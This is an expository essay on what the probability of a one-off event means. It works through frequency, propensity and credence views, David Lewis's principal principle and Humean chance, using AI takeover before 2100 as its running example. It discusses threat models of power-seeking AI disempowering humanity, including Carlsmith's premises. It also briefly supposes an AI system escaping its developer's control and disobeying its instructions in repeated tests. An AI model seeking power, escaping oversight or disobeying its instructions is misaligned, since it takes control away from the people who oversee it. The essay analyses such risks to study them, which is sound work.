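# The probability of one-off catastrophes: the principal principle, imprecise credences and AI takeover

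## What can the probability of a one-off event mean?

The question "How likely is AI takeover before 2100?" concerns a one-off event, one with no earlier instances and no prospect of repeated trials. AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans die out. People who study the risk often answer with a number, such as 1% or 10%. But "probability" has several meanings, and under some of them a takeover has no probability at all, so it matters which meaning they intend.

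Someone who asks for the probability of an AI takeover may want a frequency, which is the share of comparable cases in which a takeover occurred. She may want a chance, which is an objective probability that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Or she may want a credence, which is a person's degree of belief that a takeover will occur, measured from 0 to 1. The three are easily confused in everyday speech. The philosopher Vranas (2001), in *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, discusses a psychiatrist who warned patients that on Prozac they had a "30–50% probability" of developing a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, but many patients thought that 30–50% of their own sexual encounters would go wrong. Vranas points out that the same words could also state the chance that the drug sets off some mechanism in this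 particular patient, or the doctor's confidence about this patient, and that neither reading requires a class of other patients. He doesn't regard these concepts as rivals, because they are concepts of different things.

### Frequency, propensity and credence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the simplest version of the frequency view: the probability of an attribute in a finite class of cases is the proportion of those cases that have it. For an AI takeover, the natural class would be past periods in which people lived alongside AI systems capable of seizing control. That class is empty, so the frequency is undefined. Using all the centuries of recorded history instead would give a frequency of exactly 0, but nearly all of those centuries had no AI systems, so the figure is no guide to this one. Waiting would not help, because a class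 whose only member is the present century can only give a frequency of 0 or 1, just as a coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1 however fair it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. Some frequentists have turned to hypothetical frequencies, the proportions that would emerge if the trials continued for ever, but it is doubtful that there is any fact about how often an endlessly repeated 21st century would end in takeover. Richard von Mises, who defended a theory of this kind, accepted that it gives no probabilities for single cases, and held that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all".

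The propensity view, one account of what chances are, treats probability as a physical tendency. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a "would-be", comparable to a person's habit, which shows itself over a long series of throws. Karl Popper took up the idea in the 1950s because quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to single events, such as the decay of one radium atom within 1,600 years. Some propensity theorists tie the tendency to repeatable conditions and the frequencies they would produce, which is again hard to apply to a one-off event such as AI takeover. Others allow a tendency that belongs to one situation on one occasion. If takeover has a chance in this single-case sense, that chance is a fact about the present state of laboratories, governments and machines, and it exists even if nobody can discover it. Critics object that nobody can test a claim about a single-case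 propensity, and that the word names a property without explaining it. Chances matter for belief because, under the principal principle proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, a person who knows an event's chance should normally adopt it as her credence.

A credence, by contrast, is a fact about a person. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates this with a coin that has already landed and lies under someone's hand. The coin shows either heads or tails, so "50%" describes the ignorance of a person who has not looked. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proposed measuring credence by betting prices: a person has credence 0.1 in takeover if 10 cents is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if takeover occurs. This definition is harder to apply to catastrophes, because the winner may be unable to use the money. During the solar eclipse of August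 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when the money would probably have been useless to him. A common solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not she ever places the bet. She may also have no single fair price, so some philosophers represent belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Neither complication depends on whether the event has happened before. Anyone who can understand the proposition "AI takeover will occur before 2100" can have some degree of confidence in it.

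### What coherence requires

Andrei Kolmogorov set out the standard axioms of probability in 1933. In their elementary form there are only a few:

- no probability is below 0;
- a proposition that is certain to be true has probability 1;
- if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent. Suppose that a forecaster, Ana, is thinking about takeover before 2100 and also about a possible warning sign, that some AI system escapes its developer's control for more than a month before 2040. Her (invented) credences in the four combinations are these:

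| | Escape before 2040 | No escape before 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover before 2100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| No takeover before 2100 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The four numbers add up to 1, as they must, and by the sum rule her credence in takeover is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Now suppose she kept the two figures in the top row but priced takeover at 0.08. A bettor could sell her a bet on takeover with an escape for 9 cents and a bet on takeover without one for 1 cent, then buy from her a bet on takeover for 8 cents, with each bet paying $1. If takeover happens, he pays out on one bet and collects on another. If it doesn't, none of the bets pays. Either way he keeps the 2 cents he made on the trades. Such a package of bets is called a Dutch book. A theorem shows that anyone whose betting prices violate the axioms is open to a Dutch book, and a converse theorem shows that anyone whose prices are coherent, meaning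 that they obey the axioms, is not. Defenders of the axioms conclude that rational credences must be coherent.

The axioms govern credences at one moment. A further rule, conditionalisation, governs change over time. The conditional probability of takeover (T) given an escape (E) is

P(T | E) = P(T and E) / P(E),

which for Ana is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. Conditionalisation requires that if she becomes certain that an escape has occurred, and learns nothing more, her new credence in takeover should be 25%. If 2040 arrives without an escape, it should fall to 0.01 / 0.64, or about 1.6%.

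None of this shows that Ana was right to begin at 10%. Her colleague Ben begins at 0.1%. He agrees with her that the probability of an escape is 0.9 if takeover is coming and 0.3 if it is not. Ben is coherent too, and when he learns of an escape he correctly moves to about 0.3%. Both have followed every rule, yet their probabilities still differ by a factor of more than eighty. Further evidence could close the gap in principle, since seven independent observations as strong as this one would carry Ben past 50%. But that assumes they agree on how strong each observation is, which the axioms do not require. If they disagreed about a coin's bias, repeated tosses would gradually bring them together. A takeover does not allow repeated trials, and people who disagree about its probability also tend to disagree about which observations are relevant to it.

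In the Stanford Encyclopedia's more extreme example, a person can satisfy both coherence and conditionalisation and still be certain that a particular sentence on a page rules the universe. Some philosophers also require open-mindedness, which means giving every possibility a probability above 0. For takeover, this would rule out only credences of 0 and 1, so 0.001 and 0.999 would both be allowed.

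### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction and catastrophe

Estimates of AI risk also differ because they are estimates of different events. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith (2021), gives the most careful definitions. It breaks the argument for concern into six premises. The fifth is that AI systems' unintended pursuit of power will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He separates the two because someone could accept the fifth and reject the sixth, for instance because they are optimistic about the world the AI systems would build.

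Carlsmith's fifth premise is very close to takeover. It does not require a single dominant system. Many competing systems could leave humans without power, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it. The phrase "permanent disempowerment" is somewhat broader than takeover, because it would also cover a future in which people willingly gave up power for good. Carlsmith sets that possibility aside, and the clause about human wishes in the definition of takeover also excludes it.

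Extinction is also distinct from takeover. Humans might survive a takeover, as chimpanzees have survived the rise of humans. AI could also contribute to extinction without any takeover, if people used it to design a pathogen that killed everyone. "Catastrophe" without an adjective is broader than any of these terms and often includes disasters that kill a great many people but leave the survivors in charge.

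The probability axioms imply that extinction by way of takeover cannot be more probable than takeover. If Ana gives takeover 10% and thinks that three in ten takeovers would kill everybody, her credence in extinction by that route is 3%. A reader who confuses the two events might see "10%" in one article and "3%" in another and think that two experts disagree, when both figures could come from Ana.

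Such slippage is common, even among critics of the numbers. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "existential risk" in the title but mostly discuss forecasts of human extinction, with a separate set for catastrophes short of it. They also mention the popular shorthand "p(doom)", which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put at 15%. It is unclear which of the outcomes above she meant. Dates cause similar confusion. Carlsmith first put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at above 10%. These are not estimates of extinction, and a figure for 2100 would have to include three more decades of risk.

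### A coin, an asteroid and a takeover

If we can always form a credence in a unique event, what distinguishes a good one from a guess? To help answer this, we can compare AI takeover with two cases where almost everybody is content to use a number.

We can estimate the probability that a coin lands heads from both past tosses and physical theory. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023), 48 people tossed coins 350,757 times and got 175,421 heads, or 50.01%. On the standard physical model, a toss is deterministic and appears random because of small differences in how the coin leaves the hand. An extension of that model predicted that a coin would land on the side it started from about 51% of the time, and the observed figure was 50.8%. So even for a coin toss, the right probability depends on what a person knows. Someone who has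 not seen the coin's starting position should say 50% for heads, while someone who saw heads facing up has reason to go slightly higher, and higher still if the tosser is the one participant whose coins landed same side up in 60% of tosses. These adjustments are small, but more tosses can test them.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a closer parallel, since nobody can repeat its approach to Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers still published a probability of impact in early 2025 and revised it almost daily. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It dropped to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within the week to 0.004%. By mid-June it was below 0.0000081% (Georgia Tech, 2025).

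The probability changed because astronomers learned more about the asteroid's course, not because the course itself changed. From their observations they calculated the range of places where the asteroid could be on the day, a long thin strip that the planetary scientist Richard Binzel, in Smithsonian Magazine, compared to a fettuccine noodle. The probability of impact was the fraction of the strip that Earth covered. New observations shortened the strip, and while Earth still lay under it, Earth covered a larger fraction and the probability rose. If Earth covers one part in 43 of the strip, the probability is 2.3%; if the strip shrinks to 32 parts, it is 3.1%. Then the remaining strip moved away from Earth and the probability collapsed. When Georgia Tech explains a 1% impact probability as a hit "in 1 of 100 cases", the cases are possible trajectories that fit the data, not repeated events,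 since this asteroid has only one encounter with Earth on that date. The published probability is best understood as a credence, and an unusually well-founded one, because the laws of motion are not in dispute and anyone with the same observations and the same model of measurement error would arrive at nearly the same number.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related calculation for undiscovered asteroids. Researchers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how frequency declines with size, then extrapolate to large impacts that no one has observed. With data from nuclear weapons tests and some physical assumptions, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. This calculation also gives a defensible probability for a catastrophe without precedent in human history. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the method works because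 the system is purely physical.

Estimates of the probability of AI takeover have neither kind of support. There is no series of small takeovers from which to extrapolate to a large one, and no accepted equation connects the present state of AI to the outcome, which depends on technical progress and on what governments and companies decide to do. Carlsmith instead estimates the steps one at a time. For example, he gives 65% to the claim that building the relevant kind of system will be possible and affordable by 2070. He gives 40% to the claim that, if such systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them, safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. Separating the steps helps readers see where they disagree with him, but each input is a judgement, and he calls the result "highly-unstable" and subjective. His estimate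 roughly doubled in a year, a proportional change about as large as that in the asteroid's estimated probability between 18 and 19 February. The astronomers could trace their change to a night's observations and a calculation that others could repeat, whereas Carlsmith's readers have no agreed calculation for checking whether his estimate should have doubled, stayed the same or fallen.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this contrast that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with assigning probabilities to unique events. They also accept that better grounds for the numbers could emerge, though they do not expect it. Von Mises would have dismissed the whole exercise as meaningless, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor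 accept that "10%" is a meaningful answer to the question about takeover but complain that nobody has given a sceptic a reason to prefer it to 0.01%. Ana and Ben are in the same position. Both are coherent and respond to evidence as the rules require, but neither has yet given the other a reason to change their estimate. What besides coherence could favour one value over another?

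## What does the principal principle say?

Knowing the chance of an event could favour one credence over another. If Ana and Ben both knew that takeover before 2100 had a chance of 10%, Ben's credence of 0.1% would look like a mistake, even though it is coherent. The principal principle makes this a rule. Lewis named the principle in his 1980 paper *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, where he introduces it with a short quiz about a coin that someone will toss at noon.

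Suppose you are sure that a coin to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else that bears on the toss. Your credence in heads should be 50%. Now suppose you learn that the coin's centre of mass is displaced, that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, and that duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. This should probably make you doubt that the chance is 50%. But if you somehow remain sure of it, your credence in heads should stay at 50%, because these facts matter only as evidence about the chance. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin landed heads. You are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but your credence should now be close to 100%, because the report bears directly on the outcome.

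### The rule and its parts

Let A be any proposition, such as "the coin lands heads". Let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and let E be any further information that is compatible with X and admissible at t. The principle requires that, for every reasonable initial credence function C,

C(A | X and E) = x.

The function C represents the opinions a reasonable person would have before she had any evidence. Conditionalising C on everything she has learned gives her present credences. No one has ever been in that starting position, but Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, suggests that we can treat a reasonable person's beliefs as if they had arisen in this way. Lewis doesn't define "reasonable", but he requires C to obey the probability axioms and to give every possibility a credence above zero. Beyond that, he relies on our ability to recognise unreasonable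 beliefs.

Lewis means the chance in X to be a single-case chance, so his principle could apply to a one-off event. The time t matters because chances change. In his example, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 and choose each turn by tossing a coin. Your chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns and 78% at 11:45 after some good ones. Once you arrive, it stays at 100%.

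The principle ties your credence in A to the hypothesis that A's chance is x. It does not require your credence to equal A's actual chance. If a coin is fair but you have good reason to think it biased, your credence in heads can reasonably differ from 50%, and Lewis calls it absurd to deny this. So even if takeover has a chance, that chance does not constrain Ana's credence until she has some opinion about what it is.

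### Admissible evidence

How the principle applies depends on which evidence counts as admissible. If no evidence did, the principle would never apply, and if all evidence did, it would contradict the probability axioms by requiring someone who knows that a fair coin fell heads to have a credence of 50% in heads. Lewis doesn't define admissibility, but his general idea is that admissible evidence affects your credence in an outcome only by affecting your credence about its chance. He names two kinds of information that are normally admissible at a time t. The first is information about history up to t, including every earlier toss and every detail of the coin's structure. The second is information about how chances depend on history, for example that any coin with a certain structure would be fair.

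By this standard, nearly all the evidence that people cite about takeover is admissible today, because it concerns what existing AI systems and the companies that build them have already done. A person who knew the present chance of takeover should therefore keep her credence equal to that chance, regardless of this evidence.

Critics have asked for a proper definition of inadmissible evidence. *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* points out that if it is defined as whatever overrides the chances, the principle is empty, because it just means "follow the chances unless you have a reason not to". The paper instead proposes a physical test, under which information overrides the chances only if nobody could derive it from the laws of motion, a standard statistical assumption about how the universe began, and the past events that could have influenced the person whose credence is at issue.

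Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, find a further problem when they formalise admissibility. On a common formal reading, admissible evidence E makes no difference to the credence in A once the chance is given, so C(A | X and E) = C(A | X). Admissibility then can't depend only on the time, although Lewis first assumed that it did. Suppose E is admissible and has a chance of 0.3. If we put E in place of A, the principle requires a credence of 0.3 in E given E, but the probability axioms require 1. So evidence can at best be admissible with respect to a particular proposition.

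Even this weaker notion is fragile. If you roll a fair six-sided die and learn that the result is odd, the probability of a 4 or a 5 remains 1/3. With a fair five-sided die, ruling out some of the faces, but not all, always changes the probability of a 4 or a 5 from 2/5. Wroński and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever a chance hypothesis is true in a prime number of worlds that the person considers equally probable. A hypothesis true in 4,482 such worlds allows some admissible evidence, but one true in 4,481 or 4,483 allows none. They would prefer to drop admissibility and require only that C(A | X) = x.

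The prime-number result assumes equally probable worlds and exact equality, so it is a stronger objection to a particular formal treatment than to the idea that a coin's earlier tosses matter only through its chance. Dropping admissibility also has a drawback, because the shorter rule doesn't specify which parts of Ana's lifetime of evidence should leave her credence at the chance.

### When the chance is unknown

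People rarely know a chance exactly. In the last question of Lewis's quiz, you give 27% credence to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% to a chance of 35% and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should be

(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62.

This follows from the principle and the axioms. Suppose that the hypotheses X₁, X₂ and so on give A the chances x₁, x₂ and so on, and that exactly one of them is true. By the axioms, your credence in A given your evidence E is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of C(Xᵢ | E) × C(A | Xᵢ and E). The principle allows you to replace the second factor with xᵢ, so

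C(A | E) = Σ C(Xᵢ | E) × xᵢ.

In words, your credence should equal the expected chance, which is the average of the possible chances weighted by your credence in each.

If takeover has a chance, which the next section questions, Ana's credence of 10% could come from certainty that the chance is 10%, or from a 10% credence that the chance is 91% and a 90% credence that it is 1%. Ben could arrive at about 0.1% by giving 99% credence to a chance of 0.05% and 1% credence to a chance of 5%. All of these states of mind satisfy the principle, so it turns Ana and Ben's disagreement about takeover into one about the chance of takeover, without settling it.

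The principle is more useful for a coin, because it fixes how strongly each observation supports each hypothesis. Suppose two people disagree about whether a coin's chance of heads is 50% or 80%, and then see eight heads in ten independent tosses. The probability of that result is about 0.04 on the first hypothesis and 0.30 on the second. Both people must therefore treat the result as favouring the second hypothesis by a factor of about seven, whatever they believed beforehand. Lewis shows that as the tosses accumulate, most of their credence will end up on chances close to the observed frequency, unless their starting opinions were hopelessly biased. His principle makes them agree about the strength of the evidence, which the axioms alone did not. But this works only when the rival hypotheses assign chances to things that people can observe, and nobody has detailed hypotheses of this kind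 about takeover.

If a person knows only that a chance lies between a and b, every xᵢ in the sum lies between a and b. The weights add up to 1, so her credence must also lie in that range. If Ana and Ben learned that the chance of takeover was between 1% and 30%, Ben would have to raise his credence to at least 1%, while Ana could keep hers at 10%. If they were only 95% sure of these limits, the remaining 5% of their credence could go to any chances from 0 to 1, so their credence in takeover could be anywhere from 0.95% to 33.5%.

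The principle permits any credence inside the range, including 2% and 29%, depending on how a person distributes her credence over the possible chances. Someone who spreads her credence evenly will arrive at the midpoint, 15.5%, but the principle does not require an even spread. Some philosophers have argued that it implies a rule of equal treatment, a claim that Wroński and colleagues reject with a counterexample. Ana may have a precise credence of 10% while knowing only that the chance lies between 1% and 30%, so the range does not represent her state of belief.

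### Chances that undermine themselves

The principle conflicts with an account of chance that Lewis himself wanted to hold. On this account, called Humean after David Hume, the chances depend only on the pattern of events in the whole history of the world, including the future. On one version, the true chances are those in whichever set of laws best summarises that history. The half-life of tritium, about 12.26 years, would then depend partly on how tritium atoms decay in centuries to come. But Lewis noted that there is a tiny chance that far more tritium atoms will exist in the future than have existed so far, and that each will decay within minutes. If that happened, the half-life would have been much shorter than 12.26 years all along. Such a future is called an undermining future, because the theory that gives it some chance of happening would be false if it happened.

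A simplified version of an example from Briggs shows why this leads to a contradiction. Suppose that only two coin tosses remain in the history of the universe, and that according to the true theory of chance each has a 1/4 chance of heads. Two heads would change the overall pattern enough to make the theory false, while any other result would leave it true. The chance of two heads according to the theory is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the principle requires a credence of 1/16 in two heads, given the theory. But the theory can't be true if both tosses land heads, so the axioms require that credence to be 0.

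Briggs shows that it isn't enough to exempt undermining futures from the principle, as the philosopher Carl Hoefer proposed. "Both coins land the same way" has a chance of 5/8 and does not by itself rule out the theory, so the principle still applies to it. Since two heads gets a credence of 0, two tails must get 5/8. "The first coin lands tails" has a chance of 3/4, which leaves 1/8 for tails followed by heads. By the same reasoning, heads followed by tails gets 1/8. The credences in the four possible results then add up to 7/8 instead of 1.

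In 1994 Ned Hall, Michael Thau and Lewis published papers on the problem in a single issue of the journal *Mind*. Thau observed that on a Humean account, information about the chances is partly information about the future, since it implies that no undermining future will occur. It is therefore inadmissible, and the old principle almost never applies. Hall and Lewis replaced it with the New Principle:

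C(A | theory and history) = chance(A | theory).

Here the history is everything that has happened up to a certain time, and the chance is the one that the theory assigns at that time. Instead of adopting the theory's chance for A, a person adopts the chance for A on the condition that the theory is true. In the example, this removes the 1/16 for two heads and rescales the rest:

| Result | Chance according to the theory | Credence under the New Principle |
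|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/16 | 0 |
| Heads, then tails | 3/16 | 1/5 |
| Tails, then heads | 3/16 | 1/5 |
| Two tails | 9/16 | 3/5 |

The two principles give different answers here because two tosses make up the entire future. In general, the answers differ by at most the chance the theory assigns to its own falsehood, which is 1/16 in the example. If a theory assigns a 99.9% chance to its own truth, the answers differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. That difference could still matter for a catastrophe whose chance is about 0.1%, but only if the catastrophe would greatly change the pattern on which the chances depend.

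People who reject the Humean account don't need the correction. The seminar notes *The New Principle* (2006) describe a world whose whole history is 100 coin tosses in a certain order. Intuitively, the chance of heads on each toss could have been 1/2 or 1/3, and the same sequence could have come up either way. If so, history does not determine the chances, and a theory of chance can assign probability 1 to its own truth, in which case the old and new principles coincide.

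It is less clear why anyone should follow the New Principle if Humeans are right about chance. Hall compares chance to a good advice columnist, whom we trust because she is better than we are at weighing the information we give her. We trust an eyewitness for a different reason, which is that she has information we lack. If chance is like the columnist, we should match our credences to the chances conditional on everything we are taking for granted, including the truth of the theory, as the New Principle requires. Briggs replies that Humeans cannot use this comparison. If the future partly determines the chances, they are a good guide because they reflect events we have not yet seen, so chance is more like a hesitant eyewitness.

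### Can anyone satisfy the principle?

Wroński and colleagues approach consistency differently, by asking whether any credences satisfy the original principle, which most of the literature had taken for granted. Such credences do exist. In a small example, a person has credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 in three possible worlds. In the first two worlds, one chance function holds, and it gives them chances of 1/3 and 2/3. In the third world, a second chance function holds, and it gives that world a chance of 1. Her credence in the first world, given that the first chance function is the true one, is 1/7 divided by 3/7, or 1/3, as the principle requires. The other cases also satisfy the principle.

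Their main theorem is more general. It concerns a person who has credences in some propositions and wants to add credences about which of several chance functions is the true one. She can do this in accordance with the principle, without changing her existing credences, if and only if each chance function, when multiplied by some positive constant, is below her credences wherever they are above zero and is zero wherever they are zero. When there are finitely many possibilities, this means only that she must not give zero credence to anything that has a positive chance according to one of the functions. The theorem covers even chance functions that do not assign chance 1 to their own truth, which earlier work had seemed to exclude. It can cover them because the chance functions assign no chances to the added propositions about chance. The theorem shows that the principle is consistent, but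 it does not solve the Humean's problem, which arises when a theory does assign a chance to its own truth.

Belot (2024), in *Unprincipled*, shows how serious the Humean's difficulty can be. He models worlds as endless sequences of zeros and ones and examines five simple theories that derive chances from these sequences. Under some of the theories, no initial credences satisfy a weak version of the principle. Any initial credences that a computer could calculate violate it under all five, so a finite reasoner could not follow it.

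### Why should credence follow chance?

Lewis supports the principle with his quiz rather than a proof. He hopes readers will find the answers obviously right and accept them as evidence for the principle. Others want an explanation of why credences should match known chances. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* claims that no existing theory of chance provides one, and then offers its own.

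A traditional defence of the principle appeals to long-run success. If a coin has the same chance of heads on every toss and the tosses are independent, then over many tosses the frequency of heads will very probably be close to that chance. Someone who prices bets on heads at the chance will therefore come close to breaking even per bet, while someone who uses another price can expect to lose steadily to anyone who knows the chance. But a takeover would be a one-off event, so there is no long run. A defender might pool it with other one-off events, since of a thousand unrelated events with a 10% chance each, about a hundred will probably occur. Ben could answer that he was asked about takeover and has no interest in the other 999. The argument is also circular. As Lewis points out, there is always some chance that the frequency will differ from the chance by any given amount. "Very probably"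 is therefore a statement about chance, and it gives us confidence in success only if we already let chances guide our credences.

A more recent defence replaces betting with accuracy. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017), in *The Double Life of Probability*, traces the approach to de Finetti and to later work by James Joyce, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew. It treats the avoidance of inaccuracy as the basic aim of credence, and rejects credences if some alternative is sure to do better. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If an event has chance x, the expected score of a credence c is

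x(1 − c)² + (1 − x)c² = (c − x)² + x(1 − x).

The last term does not depend on c, so the expected inaccuracy is lowest when c = x. If takeover has a chance of 10%, the expected score is 0.09 for Ana's 10% and about 0.0998 for Ben's 0.1%. The same calculation supports the rule for intervals. If the chance is between 1% and 30%, moving from 0.1% to 1% lowers the expected inaccuracy wherever in that range the chance lies. We can't choose between 5% and 20% this way, because 5% does better if the chance is 2% and 20% does better if it is 25%.

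Unlike the argument from the long run, this one works for a single event, but it doesn't guarantee that Ana's credence will be more accurate than Ben's. If takeover has a 10% chance, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen and that Ben's credence will turn out more accurate. Ana's is more accurate only on average, weighted by the chances, so a sceptic who doubts that chances should guide belief can also doubt that this average matters. Someone who accepts that chances should guide belief has no reason to make an exception for an event that can happen only once, provided that the event has a chance at all.

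## Does AI takeover have an objective chance that credence could match?

Whether AI takeover has an objective chance depends on what chances are. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) notes that there is little agreement about this, although quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both rely on chances. On some accounts, nearly every possible event has a chance, including events that can happen only once. On others, only the outcomes of certain well-defined situations, such as spins of a roulette wheel, have chances. The principal principle might then not apply to takeover.

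### A propensity that nobody can measure

AI takeover most clearly has an objective chance if chances are single-case propensities. Spohn's *Chance and Necessity* describes a radical version of this view, on which a propensity is a tendency of the entire world, as it has developed up to now, to continue in one way or another. Spohn leaves open whether every proposition has a chance, but he is willing to assume that all matters of particular fact do, and takeover would be one. Today's world would then have a tendency towards takeover of some definite strength, such as 0.1%, 10% or 60%.

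Physicists measure a radium atom's propensity to decay by counting decays among many radium atoms. Measuring the world's propensity to produce a takeover in the same way would require many worlds with the same history as ours. People can sometimes judge that one propensity is greater than another. For example, the propensity for takeover would presumably be weaker if every company stopped training more capable systems. But we can't infer from this how strong it was to begin with.

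Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, doubts that we can learn about propensities even from repeated trials. Suppose a coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses. We conclude that its propensity to land heads is close to 60%, because a propensity of 50% would have made so many heads very improbable. But "improbable" here refers to a low propensity, so the argument already assumes that chances should guide belief, as does the long-run defence of the principal principle. Hall holds that guiding credence is part of the concept of chance, so nobody has to prove that chances do it. Hoefer answers that Hall asserts this without arguing for it.

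Even if Hall is right, Ana can't match her credence to a propensity whose value she doesn't know. Under the principal principle, her credence should equal the expected chance, but she has to supply the weights for the possible chances herself.

### Chances from the best summary of history

Lewis rejected propensities of this kind. In 1994 he settled on the best-system account, the version of the Humean view on which chances come from the laws that best summarise the world's history. Dardashti, Glynn and colleagues (2014), in *Unsharp Humean Chances in Statistical Physics*, explain three criteria for comparing candidate systems of laws. A system is strong if it covers many kinds of situation, simple if its axioms are few and simple, and well fitting if it gives a high probability to what happened. The chances are the probabilities given by the system that best balances these three criteria.

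For example, a world might consist of ten coin tosses, five of which land heads. A law that gives heads a chance of 50% on every toss gives the actual sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. A law that gives heads a chance of 90% is about as simple, but it fits much worse because it gives the same sequence a probability of about 1 in 169,000. A list of the ten results would fit perfectly, and it might be short enough to be the best description. For ten billion tosses, such a list would be far too long, and the 50% law would be better.

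Probabilistic laws are general, so they can give a chance to an event that has never happened. A theory of radioactive decay, for instance, can give a half-life to an isotope that no laboratory ever makes. AI takeover could have a chance in the same way. Lewis seems to have expected the chances in our world to be those of quantum mechanics, or of whatever theory replaces it. Given a complete description of today's world, such a theory might assign a chance to every physically possible future. The chance of takeover would then be the sum of the chances of all the futures in which it happens.

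David Albert and Barry Loewer have proposed another way to derive the chances of large-scale events. Their system consists of the basic laws of motion, the statement that the universe began in a particular low-entropy (roughly, highly ordered) state, and a uniform probability distribution over all the microscopic arrangements compatible with that beginning. They argue that many of the probabilities used outside fundamental physics follow from these axioms. To find the chance of takeover, one would take the arrangements that also agree with the world's large-scale history up to now and calculate the share that lead to a takeover. If 4% do, the chance is 4%. The asteroid's impact probability was the same kind of share.

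Nobody can carry out this calculation for takeover, because it would require following every particle on Earth for decades and defining takeover in terms of particles. So on the best-system account, takeover may well have a chance, but its value is as inaccessible as that of a propensity. On Lewis's version there may also be no chances at all, since the best system may turn out to contain no probabilistic laws. Hoefer considers this disastrous, because lotteries and card games plainly involve objective probabilities, whatever physicists discover about the fundamental laws.

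### Does takeover belong to a chance set-up?

Hoefer therefore separates chances from laws of nature. He shares Lewis's Humean view of chance but looks for the relevant patterns in everyday events as well as in physics. He compares these patterns to the shade of grey in a photograph of a wall. Each grain is either black or white, but if about 40% of the grains in every reasonably large patch are white, the shade is a real feature of the picture. Similarly, a type of outcome has a chance if its frequency is stable across many cases and the individual results look random.

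Some frequencies are not objective chances. Hoefer asks whether there is an objective chance that his 09:37 train will arrive within three minutes of the scheduled time. There is if the arrival times scatter randomly around a stable average over many months. If the train is almost always late on Fridays and on time on Mondays, and the rest of the pattern keeps shifting, there probably is no such chance, even though we could still calculate how often the train was on time.

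Hoefer's chances also require a chance set-up, a well-defined type of situation in which the outcome can occur. Given that somebody flips a fair coin, the chance of heads is 1/2. But typically there is no objective chance, not even a chance of zero, that she will flip it.

Some one-off events meet these conditions. Suppose someone builds a roulette wheel with 234 slots and uses it once. The chance that the ball lands in any given slot is 1/234, although the frequency can only be 0 or 1. The slots are the same size, the ball enters at an unpredictable point and speed, its path is sensitive to tiny differences, and vibrations and air currents disturb it further. Ordinary roulette wheels share these features, so the stable pattern in their results extends to the new wheel.

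Nothing comparable supports an objective chance of AI takeover. The set-up might be "a civilisation builds AI systems that are better than it is at gaining power", but Earth provides at most one case, and no wider family of similar set-ups has known chances. The possible outcomes are not symmetrical like the slots on a roulette wheel. Whether a takeover happens also depends on what companies decide to build and what governments allow, and these decisions are more like deciding to flip a coin than like the flip itself. Some of the steps towards takeover may have chances. If engineers ran the same AI system on the same test thousands of times, it might disobey its instructions at a stable rate. But that rate would apply only to that system and that test, and an estimate of takeover would still need probabilities for all the other steps.

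Someone who thinks takeover has an objective chance could appeal to the rest of the universe, since Hoefer's patterns include events that nobody on Earth will ever observe. If millions of civilisations elsewhere build such systems, and a stable 12% of them lose control, then takeover has a 12% chance in that set-up. That might still be the wrong chance for us to use. In Hoefer's example, a 39-year-old woman may have one chance of developing breast cancer within a year as a member of her age group and another as a woman who has breastfed. Both are objective, but anyone who knows both, and knows that she has breastfed, should use the second. She would prefer to know her own personal chance, but Hoefer suspects it may not exist, and nobody could discover it in any case.

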